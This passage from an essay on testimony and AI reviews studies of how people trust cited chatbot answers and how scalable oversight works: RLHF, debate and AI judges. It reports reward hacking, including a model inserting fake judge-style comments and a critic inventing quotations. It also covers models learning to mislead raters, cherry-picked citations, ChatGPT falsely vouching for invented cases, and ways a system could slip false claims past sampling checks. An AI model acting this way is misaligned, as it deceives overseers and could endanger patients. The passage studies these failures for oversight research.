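However, this is probably not the whole explanation. Participants could identify a random link only by hovering over it, and they hovered over links in about one answer in ten. To lower the average by 0.27 points, those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each. But the answers whose random links people checked scored only about 0.6 points below cited answers in general. Part of the gap may be a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random links and the 110 who saw valid ones. Ding and colleagues' analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

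Li and Aral avoided this problem by comparing each participant's ratings of answers with and without a bad link. Their estimate is more precise, but it is still consistent with a drop of about 0.05 points, more than half of the increase from adding references. Both studies fit the view that including a link raises trust slightly, and that the link's quality matters little to people who don't look at it.

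### How often people look

Outside experiments, people rarely click the links in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked one of its links in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

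Pew inferred clicks from the next address each person visited and recorded only the first three links in each summary, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 1%. The figures also don't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, and many questions, such as how many grams are in an ounce, have short answers that don't require reading another page.

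People who ignore the links may not fully trust the answer. In a Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Even so, 60% of American adults said in February 2026 that they read the summaries, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

Chatbot users can also question an answer by replying to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This suggests much more scrutiny than Pew's click rate does, but people had chosen to share these conversations, and the study left out answers that received no reply. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a poor check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether cases it had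 invented were real, and it said they were.

Biswas and Lin found that about 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is smaller, because the records had lost some links and the software sometimes mistook other language for an appeal to authority. But a phrase such as "studies show" may make an answer sound well supported even when it includes no link for the user to open.

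Some people say they check more when a mistake would matter. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the chatbot users, 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". When asked how AI errors had affected their trust, 31% reported a significant loss, but 49% said it had not changed. These are self-reports, and people may check less often than they think.

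### When the evidence is in plain view

People do better when they can see the evidence without having to look for it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 Americans nine questions with AI answers. Three of the answers were true, three contained a minor error and three a major one. One true answer said that swallowed chewing gum passes through the body, while the version with a major error said that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question, and a third group searched Google themselves. They rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, with these average results:

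| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied results made people more sceptical of false answers without making them more sceptical of true ones. People hardly reacted to bad links in the other studies, but Nahar and colleagues gave their participants much better evidence. The results were on the screen, and about 91% of the sets contained a correct answer. They were also results for the question, not the AI system's own citations. A system that wrongly concludes that two medicines are safe together, and then looks for pages that agree, would not show the patient such helpful results.

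Participants who had search results also rated the AI system lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 for those without them. A company that wants people to like its chatbot therefore has some reason not to show them evidence against its answers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results with clickable links. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. When its answers came with sources, they relied more on the correct answers and less on the incorrect ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggests that the benefit may have come from the reputation of the linked sites. That could explain why people relied more on correct answers, but it doesn't explain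 well why they relied less on incorrect ones, since a respected name beside a false answer should make it more convincing. More likely, the people who opened the sources saw that they contradicted the incorrect answers. The researchers had chosen sources with correct information, so the links were again more useful than those a mistaken AI system might provide.

Checking sources does not catch every error. In a smaller, earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They checked sources in 30 cases, and in four of these they ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

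Designers can make evidence easier to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations each opened a small window showing the steps behind a claim. People who saw these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. Showing the analysis code was less effective at helping people spot incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to understand than the window. A medical chatbot could show the relevant sentence from a drug leaflet beside its answer, so that a patient asking about two medicines could check whether the sentence mentioned both.

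### When doctors read the citations

Even experts who read the evidence can be misled by it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They had to say whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but no group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed.

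The physicians' judgments of the passages helped predict whether CORA was right. Three physicians judged the passages for each of 192 questions, and CORA answered 87.5% of these questions correctly. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought that at least one passage supported its answer, but only 65.8% of the time otherwise.

But average accuracy can hide two different mistakes. A physician can reject CORA's answer when it is right or accept it when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measured these separately, using only the decisions in which either the physician or CORA had been right at first, but not both:

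| Situation | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the correct disease or drug can look like support even if it doesn't establish the answer.

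These figures don't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more willing to see the passages as supporting it. There were also few wrong answers. An experiment that gave physicians the same wrong answer with different passages would be better evidence.

The physicians might have done better to trust CORA blindly, like the hearers in Michaelian's account of lie detection, which complicates the view that they simply needed to be more sceptical. They ended up with the right answer in 141 of the 219 decisions in the table, but would have been right in 171 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. They would also have accepted all 48 of CORA's errors, and the policy would have worked only because CORA was usually right. CORA might do worse in a clinic, because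 the researchers had chosen questions for which CORA had rated its evidence as sufficient.

### What this means for the four views

Li and Aral came close to testing what Fricker calls monitoring. A bad link is a sign of incompetence, but their participants showed no measurable response to it. Fricker could reply, as she did to the lie-detection studies, that the participants had little at stake and that people are more careful with their own health. She could also point out that Nahar's participants did respond when the evidence was in front of them. Both replies defend people's ability to monitor, but patients who look at a link without reading further, and would believe the answer just as readily if the link were dead, are not using the citation to monitor the system.

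Anti-reductionists don't require the patient to check anything unless she has a reason for doubt, so low click rates alone are no objection to their view. They should be more concerned about Ding's participants, who discovered random links and kept trusting the chatbot as before. An irrelevant link is a reason to stop treating that system's citations as a sign of care, even though it isn't evidence that the answer is false. Anti-reductionists who expect hearers to watch for defeaters would say that these participants found one and ignored it.

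Most readers become more doubtful of false answers when good evidence is on the screen, unlike Lackey's Bill, who was too trusting to be a reliable recipient of testimony. But the same person may be a reliable recipient of an answer when a quotation is visible and an unreliable one when the answer has only a small citation number beside it. Whether a patient meets Lackey's condition could therefore depend partly on how the company designs the page.

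In two experiments, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they had citations, although the citations didn't make the answers more likely to be right. If the chatbot is an instrument, these people were using a reading without knowing what it measures. Ding's experiment showed citations to participants chosen at random, and software found the links after ChatGPT had written the answers. Li and Aral showed people identical answers with and without references.

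The participants couldn't have known this, and they may have been reasonable to expect cited answers to be better, as cited books often are. But their extra trust had no connection with whether the answers were true, so it gave them no extra justification in Lackey's stronger sense. Outside an experiment, an unopened citation may be weak evidence that an answer is right, as in the earlier calculation. We can't tell whether the 0.4 points in Ding's study are more than an unopened citation deserves, because a trust rating is not a probability. But if a patient feels surer that her medicines are safe together because there is a link beside the "yes", she has learned almost nothing about the medicines until she opens it.

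## Supervising AI systems through the evidence they cite

People who rate a chatbot's answers for an AI company have more influence than a patient deciding whether to believe one, because the company trains its system on their ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The company then trains the system to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training only teaches the system to sound truthful.

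A rater with no medical training may have to choose between a "yes" and a "no" about the patient's two medicines. If she approves the "yes" because the system seems to know about medicines, she is trusting the testimony she is supposed to check. To avoid this, she needs an easier question that still bears on the answer, such as whether a sentence from a leaflet supports it. Methods that let people judge and correct AI work they could not evaluate unaided are called *scalable oversight*, and one of them is to make the system cite its evidence.

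### Training models to quote their sources

OpenAI tried this in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that could browse the web (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). The model wrote commands to search Bing, follow links and quote passages. Software saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain name. When the model had finished browsing, it received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer.

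The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 examples of people answering questions this way. They then showed raters two answers to the same question, each with its quoted passages, and asked which was better. They told raters to look for relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy sources. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

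Nakano and colleagues used quotations because raters find it very hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, but much easier to judge how well a few passages support it, and they are more likely to agree on that judgment. The method worked well for its time. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people it had imitated. A separate group compared its answers, with the citations removed, to the most popular replies on Reddit and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time.

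DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes software that forced each quotation to match a retrieved web page word for word. Raters saw the answer, one quotation and the title of the page. They marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. The reward model learned to predict these judgments and, like the raters, was given the quotation without the rest of the page.

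Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions where its answers scored lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

But a supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues explain that the system had to quote something, and few pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings.

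The same problem could affect the patient's question. "Yes, you can take them together" means there is no dangerous interaction, and a leaflet that lists dangerous combinations would not mention a safe pair. A system that must quote a sentence may therefore have nothing suitable to quote even when the true answer is yes.

### When approval is the reward

Software can ensure that a quotation is real, but the model still chooses which one to show. Suppose ten studies have tested the two medicines together and nine found dangerous bleeding. A system that says they are safe to combine and accurately quotes the tenth study could win the approval of a rater who doesn't know about the other nine. It might do better than a system that fairly summarised all ten, since people may find a plain answer more convincing than a complicated one.

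Both teams saw this danger. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They thought WebGPT already showed early signs of this, because it tended to accept a question's assumptions. They also worried that citations made its answers look more authoritative than they deserved. Menick and colleagues gave the example of citing a study to readers who don't know that other researchers failed to replicate it.

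A model can learn to quote misleadingly without intending to, because training strengthens whatever earned approval. If misleading quotations earned it, the model will produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes models mislead people, by comparing people's judgments with the correct answers before and after training. On a programming task, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the raters had designed. Their programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

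A test gives a rater something easier to judge than the whole program, roughly as a citation does for an answer. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to expect similar trouble with citations, though their programming task involved no citations and their models are now old.

Later work at Google DeepMind followed the process in more detail. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge instead of human raters. The training used only the judge's approval, but the researchers had the correct answers and could check the judge's decisions against them. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were right. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the model earns its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

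The model's methods were crude. It began to insert comments into its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own, and it did so about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Human raters would probably not fall for a comment that claimed to come from them, but they have other weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit in training.

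Relying on a track record is harder when a system is trained on its raters' approval. A company might test its raters and find that they correctly judge 95% of a sample of answers with citations. If it then trains the system on those raters' approval, the system will produce more of the answers they wrongly approve, and the 95% figure will no longer hold. A patient has a similar problem when she reads an answer from a chatbot trained on the approval of people like her.

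### Two models before a judge

Both Nakano and Menick suggested debate as a remedy for selective quotation. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In the usual version:

1. Two equally capable models receive the same question and argue for opposing answers.
2. They take turns or write at the same time, and each can reply to what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
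3. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer.
4. If the debate is part of training, the model that convinced the judge receives the reward.

Irving and colleagues hypothesized that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one model quotes the only reassuring study of the two medicines, the other can win by quoting the nine that found bleeding. Debate may also help with claims that no single passage can support, such as the claim that no dangerous interaction exists. If a capable opponent looks for one and finds nothing, that is some evidence for the claim.

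Michael and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge could be sure they were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

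Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultations. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, so the amount of evidence quoted does not explain why judges did better in debates. In 52% of the consultations that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate did no better than consultation, partly because GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at arguing for wrong answers.

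Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Judges chose between two answers, and had these success rates:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers and debaters more persuasive, for example by having the model write several arguments and choosing the one most likely to persuade a judge. AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were. This is the best reason to hope that debate can deal with the main danger of rewarding approval. If both sides are under pressure to persuade, that pressure may help the side arguing for the truth more.

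*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single consultant. The patient with her chatbot is in this position, but the comparison makes her situation look worse than it is, because the researchers told their consultants to defend a wrong answer half the time, and a good chatbot is wrong much less often.

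The debates in both studies depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues used software to compare each quotation with the story and mark whether it matched, and they told judges to trust only those that did. Without this check, a debater could have invented a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not have found out. Debate therefore doesn't replace accurate citation, because the judge needs some evidence that doesn't depend on either debater's word. The opponent's job is to show what that evidence leaves out.

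### Debate with current models

Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

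Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI systems. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of the improvement could have come from people changing their answers more or less at random. When the researchers combined several judges' choices and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

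Judges may also respond to how debaters present the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Both debaters had the same facts and were told not to invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early piece of information that would affect how people read the rest. On average, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

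The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so jargon added at random would probably have less effect. But training would select in the same way, because it would keep whatever worked. Verifying quotations would not have helped, since neither side needed to misquote anything.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still works when models train on the judge's verdicts. They added a critic to their mathematics experiment. The same Gemini model learned both to write solutions and to argue against them, and the solver lost whatever share of the reward the critic won. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. At their best, solvers trained with a critic got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, the accuracy of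 solvers trained with a critic did not fall as training continued. A company without the correct answers could not tell when to stop training, so it would need a method that doesn't get worse with more of it.

This success depended on strict limits, however. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic often attributed made-up quotations to the solution, and the judge tended to believe them even though it could see the solution. A tool like Khan's would have caught the invented quotations, but not the critic's false claims that the solver had misread the question.

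### What an opponent's challenge is worth

Fricker thinks a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is competent and sincere. A debater who has to defend a side is not sincere in Fricker's sense, because it would say the same thing whether or not that side was right. The judge knows this, so, like a juror listening to two barristers, she cannot presume sincerity as she might with a stranger. Adding a second insincere debater does not make the first trustworthy, so if debate gives the judge reasons to believe an answer, they must come from something other than trust in the debaters.

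A supervisor's reasons for trusting an AI system can come from her own checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

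In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful ones, the judges checked less once they had a critic to read. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had done its own checking in 82% when it heard only from the proposer, but in 31% when there was also a critic. Elasky and colleagues say that these judges treated the critic's disagreement as "testimony to summarize". The critics in these two combinations were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the study can't show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking mattered more.

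This difference largely resolves the question about Fricker. Suppose a critic tells the rater that the study of the patient's medicines included nobody over sixty. If she checks the study and finds that this is true, she has used the objection as a lead and has a positive reason to doubt the "yes", whether or not the critic was sincere. If she merely notes that one model said yes and the other disagreed, she has two pieces of testimony and no more reason to trust either than before.

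An opponent's silence can be evidence too. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. How much more credible depends on how often the opponent objects to right answers and wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and that 80% of a system's answers are right:

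- Before the critic replies, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1.
- The critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.30, or 3.
- The new odds are 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

The critic's response could satisfy Fricker if the supervisor had tested the critic on answers the supervisor already knew to be right or wrong. The supervisor would then have evidence about this answer that did not rest on the word of the system that gave it. But the critic has to accept right answers. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. If a critic objects to every answer, an objection is not in itself evidence that the answer is wrong, and the supervisor can learn only from what the objection says.

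The critic's acceptance also adds little if the two models make the same mistakes, like Goldman's guru and his followers. This is especially likely in debates between copies of one model. A test on questions with known answers might miss these mistakes if its writers relied on the same outdated leaflet as the models.

There are different reasons to value debate on other views of testimony. Anti-reductionists let the supervisor believe an answer unless she has a defeater, and an opponent with an incentive to win is well placed to find one. Such an opponent would be particularly useful to people who, like most patients, don't know what to look for. On Lackey's view, a supervisor could be justified in accepting the winning answer even if she could not reconstruct the arguments, provided that winning answers are usually right and she has some reason to think so. People who regard AI systems as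 instruments would treat the two models and the judge as one instrument, and would want someone to keep testing its verdicts while training continued.

### When the judge cannot understand the source

A sentence from a drug study may be much harder to understand than one from a science fiction story, which anyone who reads English can follow. Suppose two models debate a verified quotation from a study in which one medicine raised the blood level of another by 40%. One model argues that the increase is harmless, and the other that it is dangerous. Both quote the study accurately, but the answer depends on how much of the second drug a body can tolerate. A rater without medical training can confirm that the sentence is in the study, but she is then in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts without understanding their evidence.

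*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to change people's minds in conversation. Models that argued for a falsehood had less success with people who were already confident of the truth, but true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. A rater who cannot understand the source will usually be unsure, so a claim's being true is unlikely to make it more persuasive to her.

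Sometimes the opponent can point her to something simpler. She may not know what a 40% increase means, but she can see that everyone in the study had healthy kidneys and that the patient does not. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could break hard judgments into smaller claims like this, though they tested it only on programs and puzzles. Some questions may not break down this way. Michael and colleagues accept that the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, which would end the debate in a stalemate.

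A model may also be able to identify the right answer without being able to convince a judge of it. In another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only to do that. The researchers suspect this was because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. In medicine, too, a system might be right about the two drugs and still fail to persuade the judge.

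One alternative to debate is to have the models settle their disagreement step by step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate. The two stronger judges did slightly worse, perhaps because they could learn something from the conflict. A weak judge may well find an agreed explanation easier to follow, but if she accepts it because the models agree, she is trusting their joint testimony, which could be false.

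The rater could instead say that she doesn't know. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will at least be uncertain when a question is too hard for them, and confidence is somewhat informative about accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' study, 65% of human verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Confidence was less informative on the unfamiliar topics in Carro and colleagues' study, where people who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

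A company could discard uncertain ratings or send those questions to a pharmacist. If its rating form instead makes everyone choose "yes" or "no", a rater who doesn't understand the study will probably pick the answer that sounds better supported, and the company will train its system to write more answers like it.

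## Trust when a supervisor cannot check everything

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write a guide to which of its medicines patients can take together. The guide makes 300 claims, each with a citation, and one pharmacist has to approve it. She has the medical training to understand the sources, but checking every claim at ten minutes each would take her 50 hours, and the system could write another guide in that time.

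The supervisor could check a sample of the claims, have a second AI system check all of them, or rely on tests of the first system's honesty. For a few kinds of claim, she could ask for a proof that software can verify. Each gives her a reason to believe something, though not necessarily that the guide is safe to use.

### Checking a random sample

Sampling works best when a system does the same kind of task many times. Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot that answers thousands of patients' questions. The pharmacist picks 60 answers at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the chatbot's answers is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is:

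(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5% and 60 answers, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if the chatbot were wrong 5% of the time or more, she would have been lucky to see no errors. To find the limit for any number of checks, statisticians usually set the formula equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*:

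| Random checks, all without error | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Statisticians say she can have 95% confidence in the limit, meaning that if the true error rate were above it, she would get a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The chance that the rate is below the limit also depends on what she already knew about the chatbot, so it is not necessarily 95%.

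The limit also assumes that she recognises every error in the answers she checks. If she notices only half of them, her 60 checks count as only 30, and the limit rises to 10%. The limit applies only to the version she tested, answering the same mix of questions.

Within those limits, a clean sample is the kind of evidence Fricker wants a hearer to have. It concerns this speaker's competence on this subject, and the pharmacist can get it without understanding how the chatbot works. But the chatbot could still make many mistakes. If it gives 10,000 answers a month, an error rate just under 5% would mean nearly 500 wrong ones.

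### One decisive error among 300 claims

An average is less useful for the guide, where one false claim could kill someone. Suppose 299 of its claims are right, but it wrongly says that two blood thinners are safe together. If the pharmacist checks 30 claims at random, she has a 30 in 300 chance of finding the error, or 10%. She would do much better if the guide were worse:

| Wrong claims among 300 | Chance that 30 random checks find at least one |
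|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 30 | 96% |

Sampling therefore tends to show when a guide is careless but miss a single fatal mistake in a careful one. To have a 95% chance of finding the only error, she would have to check 285 claims, so sampling would save her little work.

She could instead check every claim that a risky combination is safe, and sample the rest. If there are 40 such claims, she would be certain to check the one about blood thinners. This is usually the best use of her time, but she has to know which claims matter. A mistake in converting milligrams to micrograms might look trivial even though several doses depend on the conversion.

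A random sample is harder to evade than checks she chooses herself, because nobody can predict it. If she always checks the blood thinners, a system trying to get a false claim past her could put it somewhere else. It couldn't plan around a sample she drew at random after the guide was finished, but a single false claim would still escape her 30 checks nine times out of ten. High average accuracy wouldn't protect her, because a system that wanted to mislead her about one claim would have every reason to get the other 299 right. A system could also mislead her without intending to. If its training rewarded the approval of people who check only some kinds of claim, errors in other kinds would have gone uncorrected.

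Sampling is more likely to catch a system that misleads her repeatedly. If each guide contained one false claim and she checked 30 claims in each, she would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error by the twentieth guide. The hospital could then stop using the system, though patients would already have followed the earlier guides.

### Asking a second model to judge

An AI judge, a language model that checks another model's work, can read all 300 claims and their sources in minutes. Suppose six claims are wrong, and the judge flags five of them along with 15 correct claims. The pharmacist then checks the 20 flagged claims and finds five errors, whereas a random sample of 20 would contain 0.4 errors on average. She should also check a sample of the claims the judge passed, to learn what it misses.

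However, she is relying on the judge's verdict that the other 280 claims are fine. Adding a third model to check the judge would restart Coady's circle, unless somebody eventually compares the verdicts with something other than a model's judgment. The judge is also a hearer, because it has to decide whether to accept what the guide says about its sources. If models accept such statements too readily, a false claim with an impressive reference could get past it.

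Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested how easily a source can change a model's mind. They asked eight models trivia questions and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then asked the questions again with a note saying that, according to "the verified source", the answer was something else. The note came with no link or document. These are the shares of correct answers that the models gave up for the wrong answer in the note:

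| Model | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

Kumar and Chopra also varied the note's wording in the five open models, where a tentative note changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one changed the most. Several models were swayed much less by a user who claimed to be an expert. Grok's rate of wrong answers rose by about 80 percentage points when the wrong answer came from a verified source, but by less than one point when it came from the user. Companies train models not to agree with users just to please them, and Kumar and Chopra conclude that such a model can still defer to a misleading source. A hospital that tested only whether its judge gave in to users would not detect this deference to sources.

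Some of this deference is reasonable. A person who is fairly sure of a trivia answer may rightly change her mind when a good encyclopedia disagrees, and the models had only their own knowledge to weigh against the note. But they accepted the word "verified" in place of evidence. Kumar and Chopra agree that models should not ignore sources, and suggest that future tests measure how well a model uses correct evidence as well as how well it resists false claims. Gemini should be tested the same way, because a judge that no source could influence would be useless for checking citations. The researchers could also extract a clear answer from only about 77% of Gemini's responses, compared with more than 90% for the other models.

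Kumar and Chopra found a partial remedy for models whose inner workings they could access. They identified a pattern of internal activity that appears when a source endorses an answer, and removed it while the model was responding. Qwen3.5 then accepted false notes 5.2% of the time instead of 42.7%. The effect was smaller in three other models, and almost absent in Gemma. They did not test whether the altered models could still learn from correct sources.

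### When a citation makes a true claim less believable

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests citations to particular publications. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It combines true and false claims with real and invented citations, so researchers can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the claim.

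Adding an invented citation to true claims raised the error rates of all seven models in the study by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini was wrong about 18% of true claims without a citation and 37% with an invented one. Real citations also increased errors about true claims in six of the seven models. The prestige of the cited publication, whether *Nature* or an obscure journal, made no consistent difference.

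Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason well under pressure from authority. But the citations were presented as support for true claims, so a model that deferred to them should have made fewer errors, not more. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, invented citations also reduced errors about false claims. These models seem to have become more suspicious of cited claims in general. This may have been sensible, because half of the citations came from the wrong field, such as a medical journal cited for a point of law. Suspicion does not explain the results for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, which made more errors about both true and false claims.

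The two studies suggest that attaching a source to a claim can make a model too trusting or too doubtful, depending on the model and the wording. Either would be a problem for the pharmacist, because the judge's verdict would depend on how a claim was presented as well as on whether it was true.

Both studies tested how models answer questions and respond to claims, not how they judge another model's work. A judge may do better if it has the cited page in front of it, and it may have other help. AuthorityBench gave its AI grader the correct answers because the grader could not check whether a cited source existed. The pharmacist has no answer key for her guide. The debate experiments are closer to her situation and less reassuring, because Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge tended to believe made-up quotations.

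The hospital could test its own judge on some claims the pharmacist knows to be right and some she knows to be wrong, showing it each claim once with no reference and once with a convincing false one. If the false references changed many verdicts in either direction, she would know not to rely on the judge alone. Software could also fetch every cited page before the judge reads the guide, so that the judge compares each claim with the page itself rather than with the guide's description of it.

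### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

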